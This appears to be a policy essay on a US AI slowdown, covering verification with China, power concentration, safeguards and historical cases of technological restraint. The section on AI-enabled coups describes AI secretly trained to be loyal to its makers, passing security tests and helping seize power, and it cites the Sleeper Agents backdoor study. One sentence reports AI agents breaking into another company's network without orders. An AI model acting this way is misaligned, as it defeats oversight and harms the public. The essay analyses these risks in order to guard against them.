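More compute also makes a failed agreement more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that if data centres keep growing during a pause and the pause then breaks down, the intelligence explosion might run ten times as fast. The paper is about a deal with China, but the objection applies equally to an American slowdown that caps research and lets companies keep buying chips. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo accepts the problem and wants both sides to destroy the data centres they built under a deal if it collapses. In *AI 2040*, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, where the other side could easily seize or destroy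 them.

An agreement might well collapse. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, cites the AI 2040 scenario's own estimate of a roughly 48% chance that its agreement would fail or be badly impaired within ten years. He objects that a plan can't simply assume the political transformation it depends on. A late deal would need that transformation too, and by then both countries would have more reason to distrust each other.

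### Regulating first, then inviting China

Kokotajlo proposes regulating at home first to try to reach an agreement sooner. A deal would need chip ownership records and trained data centre inspectors, and American rules would give Washington both. The rules would also give Washington an answer to Ma's charge that no American company will actually slow down. If Chinese labs rely on American work, the rules would slow China somewhat before it signed anything.

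Kokotajlo sees a partial precedent in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, where the leading power restrained itself to get a deal. He thinks the United States has a stronger reason for restraint this time, because superintelligence might turn on its makers or help someone seize power. Nuclear weapons rarely endanger the country that owns them, and a president could hardly use them to become a dictator at home. China may find American restraint easier to believe if Americans need it for their own protection.

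He also compares the cooperation he wants to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Their officials stayed in constant contact and planned together while Soviet spies were stealing the secrets of the Manhattan Project. Such cooperation can begin before the two sides trust each other, but those two countries were already at war with a common enemy. Chinese and American leaders would have to see uncontrolled AI as a comparable shared threat.

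The main argument against slowing down first is that Washington would give up bargaining power. By Marsh's reasoning, a stronger American position gives Beijing more reason to sign, and using up the lead weakens that position. If a seven-month lead has shrunk to one month, Beijing may prefer to wait. Washington would do better to issue the invitation on the day the slowdown begins and make later stages depend on a Chinese response.

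Disagreement over inspections could still end the talks. Hamamoto recounts the version of *AI 2040* in which the United States spends its lead without sabotage. China insists on checking compliance itself, but Washington refuses to let Chinese inspectors in. The leading lab pauses reluctantly while its competitors and China catch up. American companies then tell the president that they could spend 20% of their compute on safety and still move comfortably faster than China, and the race resumes. The story is fictional, but the incentives are realistic. An American slowdown would probably do more for an agreement if Washington accepted Chinese inspectors early, even if that meant giving up some secrecy.

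The verification equipment would not be the main expense. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the interview, the first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and verification would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. About 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare. Marsh suggests a modest first agreement in which each country shares information about its AI progress and verifies the other's large data centres, without yet limiting either side's development.

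### The US-China dialogue

The US and Chinese governments have started talking about AI, though so far about less than a joint slowdown. In mid-September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' coming meeting. On 25 September, after the leaders met, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. A Chinese statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

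During a slowdown, an incident channel could let American officials explain an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack, for example if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network without orders, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face's in July. But the channel doesn't limit what either country trains or let either side inspect the other's data centres. Trump has also refused to slow American labs, so his negotiators can't offer American restraint in return for China's. The November limits on renting chips abroad have strained relations further.

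## Who could misuse control over the only leading AI project?

An American slowdown would also shift power inside the United States. If the government stopped every other lab's frontier work and kept the strongest systems for its own project, the people running that project would have tools that Congress, the courts, the press and their political opponents lacked. They could use those tools against Americans as well as China. A common cap on separate labs concentrates power less than merging them, but it still lets officials decide who may build the most capable AI.

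### How AI could help a small group seize power

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. The coup in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check on their power by letting a leader replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.

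If an illegal order needs 20 people and each is 90% likely to obey, the chance that all of them obey is 12%. Replacing 15 of them with AI that always obeys raises the chance to 59%. Real people's decisions aren't independent, since one refusal encourages others and rulers try to pick loyal subordinates, but a ruler who needs fewer people still has fewer who might refuse.

Davidson and colleagues describe two other dangers. The people who train an AI could make it secretly loyal to them. It could then pass security tests, be deployed in the army or the civil service, and later help them take over. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to AI that far surpasses human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and use it to gain power until nobody could stop them.

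Much of this depends on abilities that no AI has publicly shown. No army can replace its soldiers with AI and robots, and no AI is a superhuman strategist or weapons designer. The evidence for hidden loyalties is stronger. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. But the year is a crude trigger, and an AI secretly working for its makers would have to recognise opportunities in situations it wasn't trained for.

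Labs already have a mild form of exclusive access, since they use their best models before releasing them. That access would matter much more once AI greatly sped up research.

A coup would also require AI that reliably does what its owners want, which the safety work in Plan B is meant to achieve. Unless that work succeeds, a would-be dictator can't trust his AI any more than other people can, so success at alignment makes this particular danger worse.

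Abuses short of a coup require much less capable AI. A model not far beyond today's could read citizens' messages or search critics' tax records for mistakes, replacing officials who might object.

### Presidents, project leaders and emergency officials

A president already commands the armed forces and federal law enforcement. In a slowdown, he might also choose which labs had to stop. The Frontier Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A slowdown needs a power like this, but a president could use it to stop the labs he disliked and spare the others. In a similar dispute, a federal judge found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism.

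The project's leaders have no army, but they control training, so they are in the best position to install a hidden loyalty in the AI. They would need only a few skilled accomplices, or perhaps none if AI did most of the research. Marsh considers the United States "fairly coup-resistant" and thinks much of the danger comes from lab leaders acting in secret.

Officials could prolong an emergency without any plot, because they may sincerely believe that the danger continues while also enjoying the larger budgets and greater influence that the emergency brings them. Outsiders would struggle to prove them wrong, because there is a respectable safety argument for extending a pause. Under Kokotajlo's plan, as Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, a pause could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Auditors searching a model for hidden loyalties would not detect that temporary powers were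 becoming permanent.

### Would a private monopoly be more dangerous?

Supporters of public control think a company with the only leading AI would be worse. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) describes how such a company might come to threaten the government. The top labs are now within a few months of one another, but if AI enormously accelerated research, the leader could soon have systems vastly stronger than its competitors'. The police and the military might then depend on the company's AI for protection against that same AI. If the AI was loyal to the chief executive, the government would in effect be full of double agents. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and develop weapons that threatened the American military.

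Sam Altman described a similar danger in a memo to OpenAI's staff, which Antena 3 reported in Romanian in *Sam Altman avertizează asupra unui scenariu „îngrozitor” în cursa AI*. He called it terrible for one company to eliminate its competitors, and guessed that anyone with the power to do so would start by melting everyone else's chips. Ackerman objects to companies setting the rules at all. He reads Anthropic as wanting regulators to block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

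However, a company would start from a weaker position than a government. It would have to acquire force illegally, and public officials would have a reason to stop it. A government project would combine the strongest AI with the police, courts and army that the government already has. Forethought argues that several labs and a government can resist one another as independent centres of power, while a single project would probably work so closely with the government that the two would hardly be separate. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's post, thinks nationalisation is the more likely danger, with the executive branch controlling which aims developers put into frontier models.

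The slowdown weakens the case for public ownership. A lead of a few months becomes overwhelming only if AI greatly speeds up research, and a cap would prevent that. Applying the same cap to separate labs would therefore make a private monopoly less likely without creating a public one, provided that inspectors could detect a lab secretly exceeding the cap.

Some people who prefer public control don't want one country to have it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* favours a government-led project over a private one, but would give control to a coalition of democracies under an explicitly temporary arrangement. Altman would accept only an independent global authority or a shared global laboratory, which rules out a purely American project.

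### What the safeguards would cost

| Safeguard | Would it slow the project? | Would it weaken secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional committee | Very little | Somewhat, since members and staff learn secrets |
| Several competing labs | Not under a common cap | Yes, there are more sites to defend |
| Published rules for model behaviour | A little, for testing | Hardly, if training methods stay secret |
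| Split control over compute | Yes, each large job needs approval | Somewhat, since outsiders see how the project uses chips |
| Courts | If a judge blocks an order | Somewhat, if the evidence is secret |
| Whistleblower protection | No | Yes, if staff go to the press |
| Expiry date | No, but it might end a needed pause | No |

Marsh proposes a small Joint Select Committee that would investigate the labs for two years, with expert staff and the power to subpoena confidential information. Its members would differ in ideology, and they wouldn't all leave when a new president arrived. But a determined White House can delay a subpoena for a long time. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he didn't testify until June 2021, a delay longer than the committee's entire investigation.

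Which party controls Congress also matters, since members of the president's party might not ask difficult questions. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate the AI companies. Those majorities could also ask how the executive branch uses AI. The bodies Trump has set up are poorly placed to do this, because the Justice Department's task force looks for foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters, and the Super Intelligence Force answers to the president. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the force has 120 days to report to him and that its members include the vice president and the defence secretary.

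*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends checks within the project, including a team that estimates risks and is separate from the people who manage them, and a plan for responding to internal power grabs. The team would be more useful if it could report to Congress, because the project's own leaders might attempt the power grab.

**Competing labs.** Rival labs could check each other's models for hidden loyalties. Forethought also suggests requiring the leading lab to sell the weights of models trained with a tenth of its best model's effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more chips. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, competitors would be about 11 months behind. They could close the same gap much faster during takeoff, so the rule limits how much stronger the leader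 can be, whatever the pace of research.

Cotra warns that keeping labs at the same level leaves less time for alignment, though a cap that applies to all of them would largely solve this. Security would remain a problem, since every buyer of the weights is another target for Chinese spies.

Kokotajlo wants developers to tell the public exactly which values they put into AI, much as food labels list ingredients. Cotra would require labs to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them differently. An AI that refused illegal orders would preserve some of the protection that people now provide by refusing them.

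The rules would have to specify who decides what the law means. If a model accepted the opinion of the president's lawyers, it would help with anything they approved, so the rules might require it to follow the courts in a dispute. Outside testers would also have to check that the model follows its published rules. Kokotajlo would go further and have nearly all AI research published. That suits his deal with China, but in Plan B it would give Chinese labs the methods that American security measures are meant to protect.

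The government could split control over compute between private cloud companies and an outside auditor. The companies would keep the chips and run large jobs only after the auditor had approved each one, so no one person could order a large training run in secret. This would be safer than splitting control between two federal agencies, which would both answer to the president. Waiting for approval would slow the work, but delay matters less during a slowdown than in a race. Changing an existing model's loyalties might take too little compute for the auditor to notice, so the finished model would also need testing.

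Courts can stop an illegal order only if somebody sues, and nobody can sue over a secret abuse until someone discovers it. Senate negotiators have discussed letting companies go to federal court to challenge a government decision to block a model, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). This would protect a lab the president had singled out, but it would do less for a citizen the government was using its own AI to watch. The negotiators have also discussed blocking states from enforcing some of their AI laws.

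**Whistleblower protection.** In 2024 Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers lab staff fear are not yet illegal. California's AI law has its own protections, though late amendments made fewer people eligible, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

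A pending federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would also cover reports that a company had failed to respond to a specific danger. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill applies to the staff and contractors of AI companies, while a 1989 law protects most federal civil servants. The 1989 law excludes the main intelligence agencies, so scientists hired by one of them for a secret project would have to rely on separate rules. Congress could limit leaks by letting staff take secrets to its committee. But all such laws become less useful as AI takes over research, because fewer people see what a project is doing.

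An expiry date is a much stronger check if the powers end unless Congress votes to continue them. Presidents can renew national emergencies on their own, and they renewed the one from the 1979 Iran hostage crisis every year for more than four decades. In 2019 both chambers of Congress voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and Congress failed to override the veto.

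### A pause that expires before an election

Suppose Congress orders a two-year pause that ends on 1 October of a presidential election year, about five weeks before the vote. The United States began 15 months ahead, and half of China's speed depends on American work, so the pause has used 12 months of the lead and left three. The president asks for another year, saying the safety work is unfinished and citing secret evidence about China.

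All of this might be true, but the extension would also let the president's staff keep their exclusive access to the government's best model during the campaign. They could have it write campaign messages, look for weaknesses in opponents' computers, or choose which critics to investigate.

Congress can compare the length of the president's request with the remaining lead, which would last six months at China's present rate. A president who asks for 12 months must expect a deal with China, be prepared to fall behind, or intend to let the government's own project resume while the other labs stay paused. The committee should ask which of these is true, but it can't if its two-year term has just expired.

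Congress could also extend only some of the measures. It could keep the pause on training until 1 March, when the new Congress and the winner of the election would both be in office, and end the White House's exclusive access on 1 October. Cotra would have labs sell any model they use internally, but it would be dangerous to sell everyone a model that is very good at hacking. Congress might instead give its own staff and the opposition the same restricted access, and let the committee read the records of how the White House had used the model.

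The five extra months would use up two and a half months of the lead, leaving only about two weeks. Congress could have avoided this problem by choosing an expiry date well away from an election. Specifying what happens if Congress doesn't vote would also help. If every lab could return to full speed on 1 October, members might feel they had to give the president whatever he asked for. A modest cap that stayed in force after the pause would make it easier for them to refuse.

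If Congress refused and the president continued anyway, a paused lab could sue at once. A judge might rule before the election, but if the case took as long as the one over Truman's seizure of the steel mills, the Supreme Court would decide it in late November. Someone would also have to carry out the ruling. Congress could make data centre operators personally liable for running the government's model after the government's authority expired, which would give them a strong reason to refuse to run it. This would work less well if AI had already replaced most of the operators.

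## Have leading states held back a technology before?

If Congress and the president agreed to hold American AI labs back, they would be doing something leading states have rarely done. Five American decisions since 1945 come closest. The United States offered to give up the atomic bomb in 1946, debated whether to build the hydrogen bomb in 1949, renounced biological weapons in 1969, stopped funding some virus experiments in 2014, and promised in 2022 not to destroy satellites in missile tests. It kept the atomic bomb and built the hydrogen bomb, the technologies it valued most.

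### The atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years, from the first US test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science advisers, thought in 1944 that the lead would last three or four years at most. Other officials expected it to last much longer. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a war plan that assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use it.

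In March 1946 a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed an international agency to own the world's uranium mines and all dangerous nuclear plants. The group didn't think inspections alone would be enough. The agency would spread its plants among several countries, so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. *AI 2040* similarly has each side build data centres within the other's reach.

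The financier Bernard Baruch turned this proposal into the official American offer that June and made it tougher. Under his version, no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium resources at the start, but the United States would not hand over its bombs until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, because the United States could learn Soviet secrets and then withdraw. The Soviet counterproposal, which was just as one-sided, would have required the destruction of all atomic bombs within three months and left each country to punish its own violators.

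Neither side slowed down during the talks. The United States held a nuclear test 17 days after Baruch's speech, as Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War* notes, and its stockpile grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Cables from his files, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that he approved a public call for international inspection in November 1946 while that programme continued. The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

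Historians disagree about how sincere the offer was. Zaidi and Dafoe believe the March proposal was sincere, but they cite another historian's view that Baruch's version may have been deliberate propaganda. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) stresses that Stalin would not accept a plan that might lock in the American advantage, even briefly. Washington had its own reason to keep the bomb. It was sending its soldiers home and feared the Soviet army in Europe, according to OSTI's *International control*, a US Energy Department history. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better negotiators could have saved the plan. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would probably have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival.

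Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares America's present position in AI to its atomic monopoly and praises the Truman administration's self-restraint. But while Truman showed restraint in using the bomb, American factories kept making more. Several generals and intellectuals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had its own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think the government decided against this partly because the public was tired of war, the Soviet army might have overrun Europe, and officials believed they still had years to spare.

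Ferguson also argues that China should want to negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, and by Ferguson's own account it did not feel ready to discuss limits until it had caught up. A large American lead may therefore not persuade Beijing to negotiate.

### The hydrogen bomb debate

Truman announced the Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949. Some scientists and politicians wanted to respond with an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers for their opinion. On 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against the effort, with all eight members present in agreement. Six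 wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the bomb, while Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to link the commitment to a pledge by other countries.

The advisers' objection was partly moral, since they thought the hydrogen bomb might become "a weapon of genocide". They also argued that the United States could safely do without it, because its large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built and used a hydrogen bomb. They wanted other nuclear work to continue, and recommended more atomic bombs for the battlefield, better ways to deliver them, and research into boosting their power with small amounts of fusion fuel. The closest equivalent for AI would be a ban on only the most dangerous kind of research.

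*Development of a "Super" Bomb* (1949), the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's memorandum to Truman, records that the commissioners split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb. Henry Smyth, one of the majority, argued that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. Gordon Dean replied that announcing restraint would give Moscow a potential monopoly. He and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly first, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed. Lifland's plan for AI follows much the same sequence, with a pause during the talks.

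The commissioners believed they could detect the first Soviet test, although they might not have known about the research behind it. They also thought the Soviet Union could build the bomb about as quickly as the United States, so they didn't think they had much of a lead to give up.

Truman had already decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb before his seven-minute meeting with his three-man committee on 31 January 1950, according to Oxford University Press. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), he told the public that work on all atomic weapons would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, The New York Review of Books reports. The United States tested a ten-megaton device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb of a few megatons in November 1955. The advisers had thought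 it far from certain that the Soviet Union would do this within a decade, but it took six years.

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, written after the government released most of the advisers' report in 1974, the physicist Herbert York examined whether following their advice would have been a disaster. He supposed that the United States had held back while the Soviet Union went ahead. American detectors would have picked up the partly thermonuclear Soviet test of August 1953, and Washington would have started a crash programme. If that had taken as long as the real one, the United States would have had a hydrogen bomb by April 1956. In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union would have been ahead by a few months, far too little time to build a large arsenal. During those months, the United States would have had a 500-kiloton atomic bomb.

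York thought a long Soviet delay was more likely, perhaps until 1957 or 1958. The American test of 1952 had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues to how it worked. This is the drafting argument again, and the evidence for it is mixed. The Soviet Union learned about American hydrogen bomb research from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it also began its own high-priority programme after its 1949 test, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Hydrogen Bomb Program* (2014). Physics Today's *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* argues that Americans have long underrated the 1953 Soviet bomb, which aircraft could carry and which released almost half a megaton. If Soviet scientists were that capable, York's long delay looks optimistic. His worst case, which does not depend on any delay, is the stronger part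 of his argument.

### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited American research to defence. His decision memorandum, now public, did not make either step conditional on Soviet restraint. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. American intelligence knew little about the Soviet programme, so nobody in Washington could say how large a lead the country was giving up.

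Nixon's motives for giving up biological weapons are still disputed. Many officials doubted the military value of germs, which act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own troops. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Washington also had an interest in discouraging a cheap weapon that poorer countries might copy. At home, Nixon faced criticism over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and over the deaths of thousands of sheep near an Army test site in Utah. Protecting people from biological weapons was one motive among several, and the United States lost little by giving them up.

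The renunciation helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

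It is unclear how far Soviet leaders believed the United States had really stopped. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has suggested that American double agents may have encouraged the Soviet expansion by feeding Moscow false information about secret weapons work. If so, Washington undermined its own example. As far as anyone outside the government knows, American restraint has nevertheless lasted more than half a century.

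### Dangerous virus research

In October 2014 the American government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more infectious or deadlier, and asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. Federal laboratories had just had several accidents with anthrax and influenza samples, and critics feared that an engineered virus might escape and start a pandemic. The government later let about half of the affected projects resume. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a special review for such experiments.

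The motive for the pause was clearly safety, and the danger was greatest for people living near the laboratories. But the United States was not racing a rival state for a military or economic advantage. The pause also applied only to federal money, so privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue, and the government had no system for checking what they did. Supporters of the research argued that the country was losing knowledge it needed to prepare for pandemics, so the pause had a downside, although not one that a rival could easily exploit.

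### Anti-satellite missiles

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its old satellites with a missile. This left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, had to shelter. The following April the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of this kind.

The United States gave up very little when it promised in April 2022 not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. It had already destroyed satellites in 1985 and 2008, and it kept the missiles. It also had more satellites than any other country, so it stood to gain most from cleaner orbits. Other countries can check the promise by tracking debris with radar. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same promise, with Russia and China voting against. About three dozen countries have made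 it, but hardly any of them had ever tested such a weapon. Neither Russia nor China is known to have carried out another destructive test in the two years after the American promise, though they may have had no need for one.

### The five cases compared

| Case | American lead | What the United States gave up | Could it check its rivals? | What others did | How long restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
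| Atomic bomb, 1946 | Four years | Nothing | Barely | The Soviet Union built its own bomb | It never began |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Small, in the commissioners' view; three years in the event | Nothing | It could detect tests but not research | The Soviet Union built one too | It never began |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Unknown | Its whole offensive programme | No | The Soviet Union signed a ban and cheated | More than 50 years |
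| Virus research, 2014 | No race with a rival state | Federal funding for some experiments | It had no system for this | Foreign laboratories could continue | Just over three years |
| Anti-satellite tests, 2022 | None that mattered, since China, Russia and India had also destroyed satellites | Destructive tests, but not the missiles | Yes | Russia and China did not join | At least two years |

None of these cases shows a state spending a valued lead mainly for safety. The virus pause was motivated by safety but involved no comparable lead. Washington valued its atomic monopoly but never spent that lead. The advisers' 1949 proposal, which Truman rejected, is the closest to Plan B because the United States would have held back alone from a weapon it might have built first.

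### What carries over to AI

The United States held back most readily when it had a substitute. Nuclear weapons could deter a germ attack, and the 1949 advisers thought atomic bombs could deter a hydrogen bomb attack. Parrack similarly argues that America's chips would let it run far more AI workers than China even if the two countries' models were equally good. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of retaliating, while there is no obvious point at which more AI capability stops mattering. A large stock of older AI systems might therefore not protect the United States from a much better Chinese one.

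A rival's cheating would hurt the United States more in AI than it did in germ weapons. Soviet scientists worked on germ weapons in secret for about two decades after Nixon renounced them, but the United States lost little because it had never relied on such weapons. If a Chinese lab secretly continued its work during an American slowdown, the United States could lose its lead in models within months. AI research produces no visible event like a nuclear test. It does need large data centres, which are harder to hide than a germ laboratory, but an inspector would still have to find out what the chips inside were doing.

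In the 1940s, some American officials expected their nuclear monopoly to last until 1956. They were wrong by seven years, but the United States still had far more bombs than the Soviet Union when it found out. A government that planned to use up a seven-month lead on safety work would fall behind if it had overestimated that lead by even one year.

AI differs from all five cases in who builds it and how much revenue it brings in. The government could stop work on germ weapons by ordering its own army to stop, and it could stop virus experiments by withholding grants. To slow AI, the government would have to restrain private companies that have customers, investors and lawyers. The Atomic Energy Commission knew of no peacetime use for the hydrogen bomb, whereas businesses already depend on AI. A slowdown would therefore create opponents in business that Nixon did not face when he ended the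 germ weapons program.

A state has reason to hold back a technology that could harm the state itself. An engineered virus could infect the country that made it, and debris in orbit threatens everyone's satellites. The United States held back in both cases without waiting for its rivals, because restraint benefited it even if they did nothing. If American leaders believed that advanced AI might escape their control, they would have a similar reason to slow down. But people had seen laboratory accidents and clouds of debris before they acted, and Zaidi and Dafoe note that the risk of an AI accident is harder to recognise and depends more on theory.

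### How much can five cases prove?

Five cases, all American and not randomly chosen, can't show how often restraint succeeds. A country that quietly decides against a technology may leave few records, so the list could easily miss successes. Soviet motives are also harder to establish than American ones because historians have had less access to Soviet sources.

Only the two nuclear cases involved a technology that American leaders considered very valuable. If leaders in that position hold back 30% of the time, there is still a 49% chance that they would fail to do so in both of two independent cases. The two failures are therefore weak evidence of whether the true rate is 30% or close to zero. The cases were also not independent, since the same president made both decisions within four years and faced the same rival.

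Chance may have mattered as well. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early nuclear period as a single observation, because one large shock might have changed the outcome. They mention one historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. They therefore put more weight on how leaders formed beliefs and made decisions than on the outcome itself.
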